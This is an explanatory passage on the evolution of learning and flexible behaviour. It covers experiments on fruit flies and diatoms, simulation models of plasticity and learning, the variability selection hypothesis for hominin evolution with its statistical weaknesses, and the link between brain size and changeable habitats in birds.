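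Learning has other disadvantages for real animals. Brain tissue takes energy to grow and maintain, and mistakes made while learning can be fatal. When researchers bred fruit flies to tolerate poor food as larvae, or to age more slowly, the flies also became worse at learning. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, add that predictions should account for opportunity costs, meaning whatever else an animal could have gained while it was learning. Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, argue that for animals that search for patches of food, the value of information depends on how useful it is and what they lose by collecting it. Animals can avoid some of these disadvantages by copying others, though what they copy may be out of date.

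### Fruit flies under controlled change

These ideas are hard to test by comparing wild species. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that such comparisons require assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable. Theorists also mean different things by "change", so two models that seem to disagree may describe different patterns. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens avoided both problems by choosing the pattern of change themselves and imposing it on fruit flies for dozens of generations.

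In their first experiment, published in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) varied two quantities. The reliability of experience is how often a fly's earlier experience indicates the right choice later. The fixity of the best action is how often the same choice is right from one generation to the next. Flies first encountered two surfaces, one of which had quinine, a bitter chemical, on it. They then chose between the surfaces to lay their eggs. The researchers raised the next generation from eggs laid on the surface they had designated as right, which was usually the one that had been free of quinine when experience was reliable, and usually the same one in every generation when fixity was high.

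A fly that follows its experience is right with a probability equal to the reliability, and a fly with an unlearned preference is right with a probability equal to the fixity. If learning doesn't itself reduce fitness, selection should favour learning when reliability is higher than fixity, and the unlearned preference when it is lower. In the earlier example, reliability is 0.9 and fixity is p. Change alone doesn't favour learning, because some changes lower reliability as well as fixity.

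The experiment lasted 30 generations. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reports in a doctoral dissertation on this work, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, that the interaction of the two quantities determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. This is good evidence for the theory because the researchers controlled both quantities instead of inferring them from a species' habitat. But fruit flies could already learn when the experiment began, so the experiment shows how selection adjusts an existing ability, not how learning first appears.

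The second experiment tested whether reliability also affects what animals learn about. For 40 generations, the researchers separately controlled how reliably odours and colours indicated the right choice, using every combination of the two. Flies that had evolved with reliable odours learned better about odours than about colours, and flies that had evolved with reliable colours learned better about colours. Biologists call such a bias "prepared learning". The flies that chose well had more offspring, whereas in artificial selection the researchers would have picked out the best learners and bred from them.

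*Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), the University of Minnesota's news release on the study, concludes that statistical reliability across generations determines what animals can and can't learn. That is too strong, because the flies differed only in how well they learned about each signal. Still, the experiment shows that learning can be specialised. In a changeable world, a population can evolve to learn better about some signals without becoming better at learning in general.

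### Timescale and predictability

Learning also competes with other ways of coping with change. Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, simulated a population that could evolve plasticity, bet-hedging or genetic tracking. In genetic tracking, which they call "adaptive tracking", a population's average trait changes with the environment through new mutations and selection, usually with a lag.

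In their main simulations, the temperature at time t is sin(2πt/(LR)), which rises and falls between −1 and 1. L is the number of time steps in a life, which they set at five, and R is the number of generations in a full cycle. If R is 1, each individual lives through a whole cycle of warm and cold. If R is 100, an individual experiences hardly any change. Before each step, individuals receive a cue to the coming temperature. Predictability, P, ranges from 0 for a useless cue to 1 for a perfect one.

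Each individual has a level of insulation, such as a thicker or thinner coat, and its fitness falls as that level gets further from what the temperature requires. Its genes can fix the level for life, set it randomly to one of two values, or make it depend on the cue, which is plasticity. Plasticity reduces fitness by 0.02 for development and 0.01 for each later adjustment, so an individual that adjusts three times after development loses 0.05 of a maximum fitness of 1. Mismatches totalling 0.2 over its life would reduce its fitness by about the same amount, so a plastic individual loses little fitness overall if the cue is good.

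Botero and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of R and P. Each simulation had 5,000 individuals and ran for 50,000 generations. Within most combinations, the same strategy evolved in nearly every simulation.

| Pattern of change | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Predictable and fast | Plasticity with repeated adjustments during life |
| Predictable but slower | Plasticity used once, during development |
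| Unpredictable, with a full cycle in one lifetime | Bet-hedging with one middling level of insulation |
| Unpredictable, with a cycle of about three generations | Bet-hedging with a random mixture of heavy and light insulation |
| Unpredictable and very slow | Genetic tracking |

Plasticity depends on a good cue. Genetic tracking works without a cue, but only if the environment changes slowly enough for useful mutations to arise and spread. When the cue is poor and change is fast, neither works, so populations hedge. Individuals' ability to anticipate the temperature mattered more than whether it followed a regular cycle or varied at random. With a perfect cue, plasticity evolved even when temperatures were completely random.

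The boundaries between these strategies were abrupt. In further simulations, population size could change, and an individual perfectly matched to its environment had an average of 2.2 offspring. When R was 1 and Botero and colleagues lowered P from 0.3 to 0.2, populations that had evolved plasticity shrank at once, and most died out. This small drop was dangerous because switching to bet-hedging required changes to almost every gene in the model, and a shrinking population has fewer chances to produce the right mutations. Populations coped with much larger changes when the same strategy still worked afterwards. Doubling the fitness penalties for plasticity moved the boundaries, so that plasticity evolved only in more predictable environments.

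*Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* (Kronholm, 2022) adapted this model to include information from parents. Parents can chemically mark their offspring's genes, without altering the DNA sequence, according to the conditions the parents had experienced. Kronholm varied R from 1 to 10,000 generations and P from 0 to 1. Offspring could use their parents' information in the first of their five time steps and their own cues after that.

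The use of parental information evolved only when the cue was reliable, the environment changed at an intermediate rate, and using the information reduced fitness fairly little. The intermediate rate probably matters for much the same reason as it does for learning. If conditions change too fast, the parents' information is out of date by the time the offspring use it, and if they change slowly enough, genetic adaptation can keep up. Parental information always gave a smaller benefit than plasticity within a generation. An individual's own cues are more recent, which may help explain why biologists usually find only weak effects of parental information in nature.

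Neither model includes learning. Genes determine how an individual responds to a cue, and the individual can't discover that the cue's meaning has changed. Botero and colleagues suggest that cognitive ability may be an example of plasticity with repeated adjustments, but their simulation can't distinguish an animal that learns from one that switches between built-in responses. The models also don't cover every alternative to learning. According to *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, random changes in an individual's behaviour over its life, which require no learning, may be adaptive when selection pressures fluctuate on about the timescale of a lifetime.

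Schaum, Buckling and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity*, provide a partial test with diatoms, which are single-celled algae. They kept populations for 300 generations under temperatures that switched between 22°C and 32°C, either every 3–4 generations or every 30–40. The two treatments had the same temperature range and predictability and differed only in timescale. Faster switching produced greater plasticity, measured by how strongly photosynthesis responded to temperature.

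Theory predicted genetic tracking under the slower switching, but the six populations split instead. Three evolved to grow better at 32°C and were highly plastic, while the other three grew better at 22°C and were less plastic. Schaum and colleagues compare this to bet-hedging by producing several kinds of offspring. But that kind of bet-hedging would need a mixture within each population, and they found very little variation in growth there. It seems more likely that separate populations evolved different solutions to the same pattern of change. If so, timescale and predictability don't always determine what evolves, even when experimenters control both.

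*Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* (Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of predictable and random temperature fluctuations on fruit flies. For 11 generations, three populations lived at a constant 27°C, three went through eight temperature steps between 21°C and 33°C in the same order every day, and three went through the same steps in a random order. To separate inherited changes from the immediate effects of the flies' surroundings, the researchers tested some flies straight from these conditions and others whose families had spent two generations at 27°C.

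The flies from the predictable regime had evolved better survival, but only showed it after two generations at 27°C. The flies from the random regime survived less well when tested directly, and laid fewer eggs after two generations at 27°C. Vinton and colleagues conclude that variation doesn't always select for more plasticity, and that predictability affects which traits evolve and how.

The experiment didn't measure learning. Its random regime was only partly random, because the researchers reshuffled the order of the steps every Monday and then repeated that order every day for a week. A fly that could learn the order on one day could have anticipated the temperatures on the next. In principle, learning could have helped, because the pattern changed but lasted long enough to be worth learning.

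### Evolving networks that learn

Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated a population of 1,000 animals in which inherited behaviour and the ability to learn evolved together. Each animal had a 10-node neural network that predicted how nutritious a food item was from a cue such as its colour or smell. Good food had cues close to an ideal value, which stayed fixed within a lifetime but shifted every 1, 10 or 100 generations by a small, medium or large amount.

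An animal lived for 500 or 50 time steps, beginning with a learning period. In each step of that period, it sampled a random food item, compared the item's quality with its network's prediction, and adjusted the four weights leading to the network's output. Each weight changed by L(Q − Q<sub>p</sub>)x, where L is the learning rate, Q the actual quality, Q<sub>p</sub> the predicted quality, and x the activity of the node that the weight comes from. If L is 0.5, x is 1, and the animal predicts a quality of 0.2 but finds 0.8, the weight rises by 0.3. After the learning period, the animal chose the most promising of five items in each step and gained energy from it. Animals that gained more energy had more offspring, which inherited the starting weights, the learning rate and the length of the learning period, but not what their parent had learned.

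The only disadvantage of learning was lost feeding time. When the ideal cue shifted slightly every 100 generations, networks that couldn't learn chose food as well as those that could, because evolution kept up with the change. The networks that couldn't learn also gained more energy, since they spent no time learning. When the ideal cue shifted by a large amount every generation, they did no better than random choice, gaining about 41% of the energy of the best item on offer.

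When the length of the learning period could evolve, it shrank towards zero if shifts in the ideal cue were small and rare. When the ideal cue shifted every generation, the learning period settled at a median of about 17 steps out of 500. Learning was more likely to persist when shifts were frequent and large. The AI researchers Robert Lange and Henning Sprekeler found a similar switch between built-in and learned behaviour in networks trained by reinforcement learning.

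The frequency and size of the shifts barely affected the kind of learning that evolved. Wherever efficient learning evolved, the length of the learning period, the learning rate and the quality of the final choices were nearly the same. Kozielska and Weissing explain that once a network could learn well, its inherited predictions stayed fairly stable instead of tracking the environment. Each animal found the current ideal cue for itself, so it made no difference how far or how often that cue had moved in the past. In earlier models, the rate of change did affect the best way to learn. Learning in most of those models altered a single quantity, while here it altered four weights that together produced a prediction for every cue.

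Lifespan had a clearer effect. Learning was less likely to evolve in the short-lived animals, and those that did learn spent fewer steps on it, though a larger share of their lives. Each step of learning takes up 2% of a life of 50 steps but only 0.2% of a life of 500. These results fit the habit-against-learner example, but theorists disagree about the effect of lifespan in general. Kozielska and Weissing cite one earlier model in which animals with shorter expected lives should invest less in learning, and another in which investment is highest for short and intermediate lives.

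The distribution of food also affected whether learning evolved. In the simulations, learning was less likely to evolve when only a narrow range of cues indicated good food, even though mistakes did the most harm in that case. Most of the items an animal sampled were almost worthless, so it learned little from them about where the good food was. A wide range of good food could also prevent learning from evolving, because a poor choice then did less harm. When the animals lived for 50 steps and the ideal cue made a medium-sized shift every 10 generations, learning evolved in about half of the runs with a moderate range of good food, but in none with a wide one.

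The results are better evidence about when selection maintains learning than about how learning first evolves. A random network gains nothing from learning at first, so the learning period might have disappeared before it could become useful. To prevent this, Kozielska and Weissing gave every animal 20 learning steps for the first 10,000 generations before letting the number evolve. In some runs, learning later disappeared and evolved again, but this happened in networks that selection had already shaped.

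The finding that change barely affected the kind of learning is also narrow in scope. Kozielska and Weissing chose the learning rule, decided which weights it could alter, and placed all learning at the start of life. Evolution could adjust the starting network, the learning rate and the length of the learning period, but it couldn't produce a different way to learn. The animals also had only one problem to solve, so more frequent shifts gave them more reason to find the current ideal cue but no reason to learn about anything else. Kozielska and Weissing propose that future models use a larger network in which feeding, avoiding predators and finding mates draw on a shared set of nodes, with separate learning for each task.

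## Did an unstable climate make human ancestors adaptable?

Hominins (humans and their extinct two-legged relatives) evolved while the climate swung between extremes that grew further apart. Richard Potts, a palaeoanthropologist at the Smithsonian Institution, proposed in 1996 that the swings themselves made hominins adaptable. Several new hominin species and kinds of stone tool appeared during unstable periods, which fits his proposal. But the match depends on a small number of events, and a larger study of other African mammals found no link between instability and the rate at which species arose or died out.

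### Savanna or instability?

Most earlier accounts of human evolution explain human traits as adaptations to a single habitat. According to the savanna hypothesis, Africa dried out, grassland replaced forest, and hominins responded by walking upright, making stone tools, eating meat and evolving larger brains. Potts writes in *Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution* (1998) that essentially every textbook before 1996 explained these traits this way. Some researchers instead favored woodland, partly because scavengers could find more carcasses among trees near water, and others favored the cold of ice-age Europe. All these accounts assume that selection pushed hominins in a consistent direction for a very long time.

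Records of past climate don't fit that assumption well. One of the longest comes from the shells of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures. The shells contain two forms of oxygen, and the proportion of the heavier form rises when the water cools and when ice sheets grow. The shells show a long cooling over 70 million years, with swings around that trend that have grown larger. Until five or six million years ago, the proportion varied by 0.3 to 0.8 parts per thousand within any million years. In the past 700,000 years, single swings have covered 1.5 parts or more. That is more than the average has changed since the late Miocene, which ended about five million years ago. On land, ancient soils give little evidence of consistently open savanna in East Africa until less than a million years ago, long after hominins began to walk upright and make stone tools.

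In Potts's account, a lineage lives through large changes in vegetation, water and animal life over hundreds of thousands of years. Genes that suit only one habitat spread while that habitat lasts but become a disadvantage when it disappears. Genes that help animals cope with unfamiliar conditions remain useful through these changes, so they eventually become more common. Past changes select for the ability to handle later ones, so the process doesn't require foresight.

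Variability selection differs from adaptation to the seasons because it requires distant generations of the same lineage to face very different conditions. A dry season may be harsh, but it recurs in every generation, so animals can adapt to the pattern. Potts explains in *climate and human evolution*, an interview with Climate.gov, that the idea came from what had happened to other mammals. The dominant grazers of the East African savanna had died out, and more adaptable relatives had replaced them.

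If hominins adapted to one habitat, their fossils should be found consistently in that habitat, or increasingly often in it over time. If variability selection is right, a single layer of rock may contain hominin fossils from only one habitat, but a thick sequence of layers should contain fossils of the same lineage from many. New traits should also appear when conditions fluctuated most, and be useful in a range of habitats.

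Evidence from the oldest sites does not clearly favor either savanna or forest as the habitat of early hominins. They lived in woodland or forest at Aramis in Ethiopia 4.4 million years ago. Researchers disagree about whether those at Laetoli in Tanzania, between 3.8 and 3.5 million years ago, lived in dry savanna or woodland. At Hadar in Ethiopia, the vegetation alternated. Potts considers this variety consistent with variability selection, but accepts that the evidence is too imprecise to test the idea properly. At Laetoli, for instance, researchers collected nearly all the fossils from the surface, so animals that lived up to 300,000 years apart look like one community.

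His predictions about these early sites are also hard to disprove. He allows that the first hominins might already have used many habitats, or might have used one and spread into others later. Almost any set of early habitats would fit one of these possibilities.

Another difficulty, which Potts himself raises, is that animals can follow a favoured habitat as it moves, so the climate can change a great deal while the conditions a species experiences stay much the same. Researchers now study this with habitat models, which use a simulation of past climate to map where conditions at other times resembled those at the sites where a species left fossils or tools. But these models can show only the conditions the species used, not what else it could have tolerated, which is part of what variability selection should explain.

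Variability selection also does not necessarily produce intelligence. Potts applies it to upright walking. Anatomists disagree about whether australopiths, early hominins that preceded our genus, *Homo*, had bodies built for walking or for climbing. He suggests that they could do both, and that this helped them survive as woods and grassland replaced each other over more than two million years. This would make them fixed generalists, with bodies that worked tolerably in both habitats. Explaining flexible problem-solving requires a further argument.

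### How a trait can win without being best anywhere

The hypothesis requires animals that cope with changing conditions to outcompete specialists over many generations, even though they may be less fit than specialists in the current habitat. Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, describe this step as controversial.

In *Palaeoclimates, plasticity, and the early dispersal of Homo sapiens*, Grove gives an example with four populations and a condition, such as temperature, that varies on a scale from 0 to 10. Three populations tolerate narrow ranges, each centred on a different temperature. The fourth tolerates a wide range, but every population has the same total tolerance to distribute, so the fourth has a lower peak and is not the fittest at any temperature.

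Suppose the temperatures from 3 to 7 exist side by side in unchanging strips of land. The three narrow populations divide the land, and the fourth can't live anywhere. Now suppose the whole region passes through those temperatures together every ten generations. The fourth population takes over everywhere because it has the highest geometric mean fitness.

The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out how long each state lasts. East Africa's main wet-dry cycle takes about 20,000 years, not ten generations. If a hominin generation is 20 years, the wet half of the cycle lasts 500 generations, during which wet specialists can outbreed everyone else. The table shows what would happen to an adaptable type that started the wet half in equal numbers with the wet specialists but had slightly lower fitness throughout.

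| Fitness disadvantage of the adaptable type | Its share after 500 generations | Survivors in a population of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.5% | About 750 |
| 1% | 0.65% | About 65 |
| 2% | 0.004% | Probably none |

So adaptability can persist through cycles this long only if it carries little disadvantage. An adaptable type 2% less fit than the current specialist would vanish before the dry half began. If it survived the wet half, its prospects would be good, because dry specialists would have done much worse and might have disappeared, leaving it to compete only with wet specialists as the climate dried.

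Several things could help it last that long. Different valleys might be wet at different times, so it always does well somewhere. Mutation might produce it again. Conditions might also fluctuate within the wet half. Potts and Faith cite an experiment in which bacterial strains with significantly lower fitness could succeed in a variable environment if they had more potential to adapt further. This advantage differs from individual flexibility because it depends on which useful mutations a strain can still acquire.

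### Generalists and versatilists

Even if an adaptable type can survive the long wait, the geometric mean favours steady success however an animal achieves it, so a fixed generalist might do as well as a clever animal. Grove imagines one wild dog with a coat of medium thickness and another whose coat is plastic, growing thick when it is cold and shedding when it is warm. Both can live in a wide range of climates.

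Whether the plastic dog does better depends on how often it grows the right coat. In the earlier example of specialists and generalists, the generalist had a fitness of 1.2 in both states. Suppose a plastic animal has the specialist's fitness of 2.0 when it responds correctly and 0.5 when it doesn't, but always loses 0.2 because of the energy that its flexibility requires. If a share a of plastic animals respond correctly in each generation, their average fitness is

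2.0a + 0.5(1 − a) − 0.2 = 0.3 + 1.5a.

Plastic animals beat the generalist if a is above 0.6. If a is 0.8, their fitness is 1.5, compared with 1.2 for the generalist. The specialist suited to the current state does better than both in every generation, but either specialist's long-run average would be only 1.0 if the two states were equally common. Plasticity therefore wins if animals can tell accurately enough which state they are in.

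Grove (2011) tested variability selection with a model of a single gene. The population began with two opposed specialist alleles, or versions of the gene. Grove then added a third allele, which was a generalist in one form of the model and a "versatilist" in the other. The versatilist had the generalist's breadth plus a fitness advantage that represented flexible behaviour in new and unpredictable conditions.

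Grove first made the environment follow a sine wave, a smooth and regular rise and fall, and generalist alleles took over the population. Grove then replaced the sine wave with a real climate record of the past five million years, and versatilist alleles took over instead, even when their advantage over the generalist alleles was very small. Variability selection was particularly strong between about 2.5 and 1.2 million years ago. That period includes the spread of the Oldowan, an early stone technology, and the appearance of several hominin species.

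The difference probably arises because a sine wave always returns to the same limits, so a fixed range of tolerance that covers those limits will always be enough. The real climate record is irregular and its swings grew over time, so later generations met conditions outside the range their ancestors had experienced.

The model shows that the real climate could have spread a gene for versatility if one existed, but not how a versatile animal would know what to do. The plastic individuals in Botero and colleagues' simulations needed a reliable cue, whereas Grove's model assumes the versatilist's advantage. A single gene is also a very simple stand-in for human flexibility, which presumably depends on many genes and on a brain that uses a lot of energy.

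### Matching hominins to orbital cycles

Potts and Faith looked for the effects of climate instability in the fossil record, starting from changes in the Earth's axis and orbit. The axis wobbles in a cycle of about 20,000 years, which changes how much sunlight the tropics receive in each season and so strengthens and weakens the monsoon. The effect is greater when the Earth's orbit is more elongated, and the orbit changes shape in cycles of about 100,000 and 413,000 years. East Africa should therefore have alternated between periods of extreme wet-dry swings and calmer periods.

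Potts and Faith used the known history of Earth's orbit to calculate 32 periods of high climate variability over the past five million years, lasting from 19,000 to 328,000 years. They concentrated on the eight longest, each over 192,000 years, because useful combinations of genes need time to spread, and a quick return to stable conditions could interrupt the process.

Geological evidence mostly agrees with these calculations. Winds carry dust from Africa and Arabia into the Arabian Sea, and variation in the dust rose or fell as predicted at 53 of 60 boundaries between periods. In the eastern Mediterranean, dark layers form on the seabed when the Nile carries a lot of fresh water. Variation in their colour changed as predicted at 37 of 59 boundaries, a weaker result, since guessing would get about half right. At one site, Olorgesailie in Kenya, 21 of the 30 large changes in the landscape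 over 700,000 years fell within a predicted unstable period of about 200,000 years.

The eight long periods fill 42.7% of the past five million years, so many events would fall in them by chance. To account for this, Potts and Faith ran null models. They placed each event's range of possible dates at random within the five million years and counted how many events overlapped an unstable period. They repeated this 5,000 times for each kind of event.

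| Kind of event | Number in the eight periods | Chance of at least that many by luck |
|---|---|---|
| First appearances of hominin species | 8 of 9 | 2.4% |
| Last appearances of hominin species | 4 of 7 | 69% |
| New stone technologies and dispersals from Africa | 6 of 7 | 4.1% |

New hominin species and technologies cluster in unstable periods, but species' disappearances don't. Potts and Faith suggest that climate may have driven the origin of these species, while competition or other pressures from living things drove their extinction.

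Potts and Faith checked whether unstable periods preserve more fossils, which would bias the evidence, and found the opposite at two well-studied sites. At Hadar, only 24 of 114 specimens came from the unstable period, although that period covers slightly more than half of the time. At Olorgesailie, only 5 of 29 archaeological levels did. The lakes that grew in wet spells probably left fewer places for remains to survive.

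The statistics are still fragile. The oldest *Homo erectus* in Africa is dated to between 1.90 and 1.88 million years ago, and the unstable period it overlaps began 1.888 million years ago. If the true date is earlier than that, only seven of the nine first appearances match, and at least seven would match by luck about one time in ten. Potts and Faith also ran three tests, and a common correction for this would require each result to have less than a 1.7% chance of arising by luck. Neither of the positive results meets that standard.

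The events in the third row of the table are not very independent either. The six that match fall in only three of the eight periods, and three of those six fall in the most recent period, from 358,000 to 50,000 years ago. These three are the technologies of the Middle Stone Age, the technologies of the Late Stone Age, and the spread of *Homo sapiens* beyond Africa. A single burst of innovation during that period, whatever its cause, would count as three matches.

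A new species also isn't necessarily more adaptable. Two of the nine first appearances are species of *Paranthropus*, heavy-jawed hominins that lived alongside early *Homo*. Potts and Faith treat the origin of *Paranthropus* as another increase in adaptability. *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution* (Maslin, Shultz and Trauth, 2015) instead describes them as specialists in habitat and diet, in contrast to the increasingly flexible *Homo erectus*. If this is right, the same unstable region produced both a specialist and a flexible species, so instability alone can't explain flexibility.

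Evidence about where hominins lived bears more directly on the hypothesis. Potts and Faith report pollen from a site in the Nihewan Basin in northern China, where toolmakers lived on and off from 1.66 million years ago. The pollen alternated between about 60% dry-grassland plants and nearly 100% woodland plants. At around the same time, *Homo* had reached Java, near the equator. Hominins that only followed grassland out of Africa would not have spread through such different places. This is good evidence that early *Homo* tolerated a wide range of conditions, but not that instability in Africa produced this tolerance or that the tolerance depended on learning.

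### A test with antelopes, pigs and elephants

Nine hominin species are too few for a strong test, so researchers can also check whether unstable periods affected other mammals. *Plio-Pleistocene environmental variability in Africa and its implications for mammalian evolution* (Cohen, Du and colleagues, 2022) combined 31 environmental records, including pollen, lake algae, soil chemistry and windblown dust, from 17 locations in and around Africa. The researchers put every record on a common scale, divided it into equal time intervals, and measured the spread of the middle half of the values in each interval.

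The combined record shows that African environments have become more variable since about 3.7 million years ago. Variability also rose and fell on a cycle of about 400,000 years, much as the orbital calculations imply. So the instability that Potts and Faith's argument relies on did occur, at least on this scale.

For the animals, Cohen and colleagues used fossils of large plant-eaters, such as antelopes, pigs and elephants, from 84 eastern African sites covering the past 3.75 million years. Their full collection contains more than 350 kinds of animal. Fossils of plant-eaters are common, and the animals should be sensitive to climate because they depend on vegetation.

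The oldest known fossil of a species may be much younger than the species itself. To correct for this, the researchers borrowed a method from ecologists who trap, mark and release animals. If a species has known fossils from before and after a slice of time but none from within it, the species must have been alive then without leaving a known fossil. Frequent gaps mean that the record misses many species, so the method uses how often such gaps occur to estimate how often species really arose and died out.

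Cohen and colleagues then compared the rates of speciation and extinction with five measures of variability: eastern African environments, tropical sea temperatures, sunlight, carbon dioxide and the oxygen in foraminifera. They allowed for a delay of zero, 250,000 or 500,000 years between a change in variability and its effect. None of the 30 resulting correlations was statistically significant, and they averaged −0.09. When they repeated the comparison for the Turkana Basin of Kenya and Ethiopia alone, the six correlations averaged −0.02.

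The study could have missed a moderate effect. Each regional comparison had only 14 points, one for each slice of 250,000 years, so a correlation must be stronger than about 0.52 to be statistically significant, even if neighbouring slices are independent. Slices this long can also combine part of an unstable period with part of a calm one, because Potts and Faith's eight periods last between 192,000 and 328,000 years. Cohen and colleagues accept that shorter cycles may have affected species in ways they can't detect with their data. Still, the correlations average slightly below zero, so there is no sign of a strong positive effect that more data would confirm.

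A more basic limitation is that the study measured the turnover of species, not their adaptability. Species that change their diet during a drought are less likely to die out or split into new species, so strong variability selection might produce little turnover. Potts and Faith did argue that instability creates new species by breaking up populations, and Cohen and colleagues' result counts against that part of the argument. But the same limitation applies to Potts and Faith's evidence, since first appearances also measure turnover.

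Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, cite an analysis that attributes 64% to 88% of the growth in hominin brain size to change within lineages rather than to larger-brained species replacing smaller-brained ones. If that is right, counting the species that arose and died out misses most of the growth.

Ben-Dor and Barkai, who favour an explanation based on the shrinking size of the animals that hominins hunted, also raise a theoretical problem. Brain volume roughly doubled between early *Homo* and late *Homo sapiens*. A larger brain uses more energy, so if the problem it solves gets no harder, growth should stop once the brain is good enough. A constant level of variability could therefore explain why hominins became flexible, but variability would have had to keep increasing to explain why their brains kept growing for most of two million years.

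According to the combined African record, it did. But Cohen and colleagues followed standard practice and removed the long-term trend from each series before comparing them, so their test covers only the rises and falls around that trend. Including the trend would not have helped much, because any two quantities that both rise for three million years will appear related. One long rise in variability alongside one long rise in brain size is too little evidence to separate climate from other causes, such as social life and culture.

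### What an individual could notice

The African climate changed on timescales from seasons to hundreds of thousands of years, and hominins could not have responded to all of these changes in the same way. The table assumes 20-year generations.

| Change | Duration | Generations | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet and dry seasons | Less than a year | Many changes in each | Plasticity, learning, moving |
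| Droughts and failed rains | Years to decades | About one | Learning, moving |
| Abrupt climate shifts | Decades to thousands of years | One to hundreds | Learning during the shift, then genetic change |
| Wet-dry orbital cycle | About 20,000 years | About 1,000 | Genetic change, gradual movement |
| Long unstable periods | 192,000 to 328,000 years | About 10,000 to 16,000 | Survival or extinction of whole lineages |

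The orbital cycle was too slow for any individual to notice directly. If a valley took 10,000 years to dry out, a hominin that lived for 30 years would have experienced 0.3% of the change. Simulations by Botero and colleagues and by Kozielska and Weissing suggest that populations can adapt genetically to slow enough change without plasticity or learning. This leaves a serious gap in the hypothesis, because slow orbital change should, if anything, favour gradual genetic adaptation over flexibility.

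Selection among whole populations might fill this gap. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* describes how this could work over many thousands of years. Types that suit easier times may evolve repeatedly, but they die out when conditions become harsh, and eventually only lineages that can withstand the worst periods remain. This can happen without any individual noticing that conditions have changed. However, the process selects for whatever gets a population through hard times, which could be a clever brain but could just as easily be a broad diet, a tough body or a habit of moving away.

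Slow climate cycles could also change what individuals experience. Potts and Faith note that the orbital cycle changes the length, intensity and pattern of the rainy and dry seasons. If the rains also became less dependable from year to year during unstable periods, learning could have been useful throughout a hominin's life. Lake levels and dust don't show directly whether this happened, because a lake that fills and empties every 20,000 years could have had very regular seasons at each stage.

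Abrupt shifts are more likely to have favoured learning. When a dry spell sets in within a few decades and lasts for centuries, people born around its start inherit habits that no longer work, but what they learn as children about food and water stays right. By the middle of the spell, inherited behaviour may have begun to adapt to the drier conditions. If such shifts came only once in a thousand years or so, something else would have had to keep learning useful for the 50 generations between them, perhaps seasons and occasional droughts.

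Ice from Greenland records shifts between severe cold and warmth within a century, or sometimes a decade. Potts noted in 1998 that cores from Antarctica show no such abrupt changes, so the Greenland record is a poor guide to Africa. *Pleistocene climate variability in eastern Africa influenced hominin evolution* reports a more relevant record, from a lake bed in eastern Africa, that covers about 620,000 years. Humid and stable episodes lasted from 10,000 to more than 100,000 years. They were separated by shorter episodes, of about 1,000 to 10,000 years, that combined drought with rapid fluctuations.

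Short episodes of stress would also fit the uneven pace of hominin evolution. Maslin and colleagues argue that new species and migrations came in bursts, which are hard to explain by a long-term trend towards a more variable climate. They propose that brief periods of extreme variability, when large lakes rapidly filled and dried up, drove much of the change. They also allow that competition between species, rather than a harsh climate, could have driven hominin evolution around 1.9 to 1.8 million years ago. Several hominin species lived near Lake Turkana at that time, when the lakes were at their largest and food may have been plentiful.

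Much later, people clearly could live with change. *Evaluating refugia in recent human evolution in Africa* examined eastern African sites from the Late Pleistocene, which began about 130,000 years ago. Few were in uniform, stable habitats, and most were in more variable ones. Some people may have chosen these places because woodland and open country were both within reach. In that case, they were already adaptable when they settled there, and the location of their camps can't show what had made them adaptable.

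## Do animals in variable habitats evolve larger brains?

Birds that live all year in changeable climates tend to have large brains for their size. But reconstructions of their evolution suggest that large brains often evolved in steadier climates and then helped birds settle in changeable ones. In some other groups, including frogs and lemurs, species in more seasonal places have smaller brains.

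### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

*Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) traces the cognitive buffer hypothesis to work by John Allman and Robert Deaner. The hypothesis is that the survival benefits of flexible behaviour make up for the energy a large brain uses. When its usual food runs out, for example, a bird might search somewhere new or work out how to open a kind of seed it has never eaten.

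The hypothesis is that larger brains make behaviour more flexible, that flexible behaviour helps animals survive when conditions change, and that changeable habitats therefore cause larger brains to evolve. The first two claims could be true without the third. Flexible behaviour might help a bird survive a harsh winter, but a larger brain might need more energy than the bird can find then. Large brains might also have evolved for another reason, such as social life, and only later have become useful in harsh winters.

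### Does a larger brain mean more flexible behaviour?

Large animals have large brains partly because their bodies are large, so researchers usually compare each species' brain with the size expected for its body. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, estimated the expected size from 2,062 bird species:

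ln(expected brain mass) = 0.59 × ln(body mass) − 2.48,

with both masses in grams. A 500-gram bird should have a brain of about 3.3 grams. If its brain weighs twice that, its relative brain size is ln(2), or about 0.69.

Several kinds of evidence link relative brain size to flexible behaviour. Biologists collect reports of wild animals doing something new, such as using a tool or raiding a new source of food. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* reviews this work, which found that birds and primates with larger relative brain sizes innovate more often. Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2009), in *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size*, found that the link in birds comes mainly from new techniques for getting food. Eating an unfamiliar food is a weaker sign of a large brain. The number of reports also depends on how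 closely people watch each species.

Tests in captivity avoid that problem. Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) gave zoo carnivores from 39 species a metal box with food inside, and species with larger brains for their size opened it more often. Breeding experiments are better evidence of cause and effect because researchers decide which animals have larger brains. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* (2025) reports that shoals of guppies bred for a larger telencephalon, a region at the front of the brain, decided faster how to avoid a model predator. Fish from the same lines had already done better in several standard cognitive tests.

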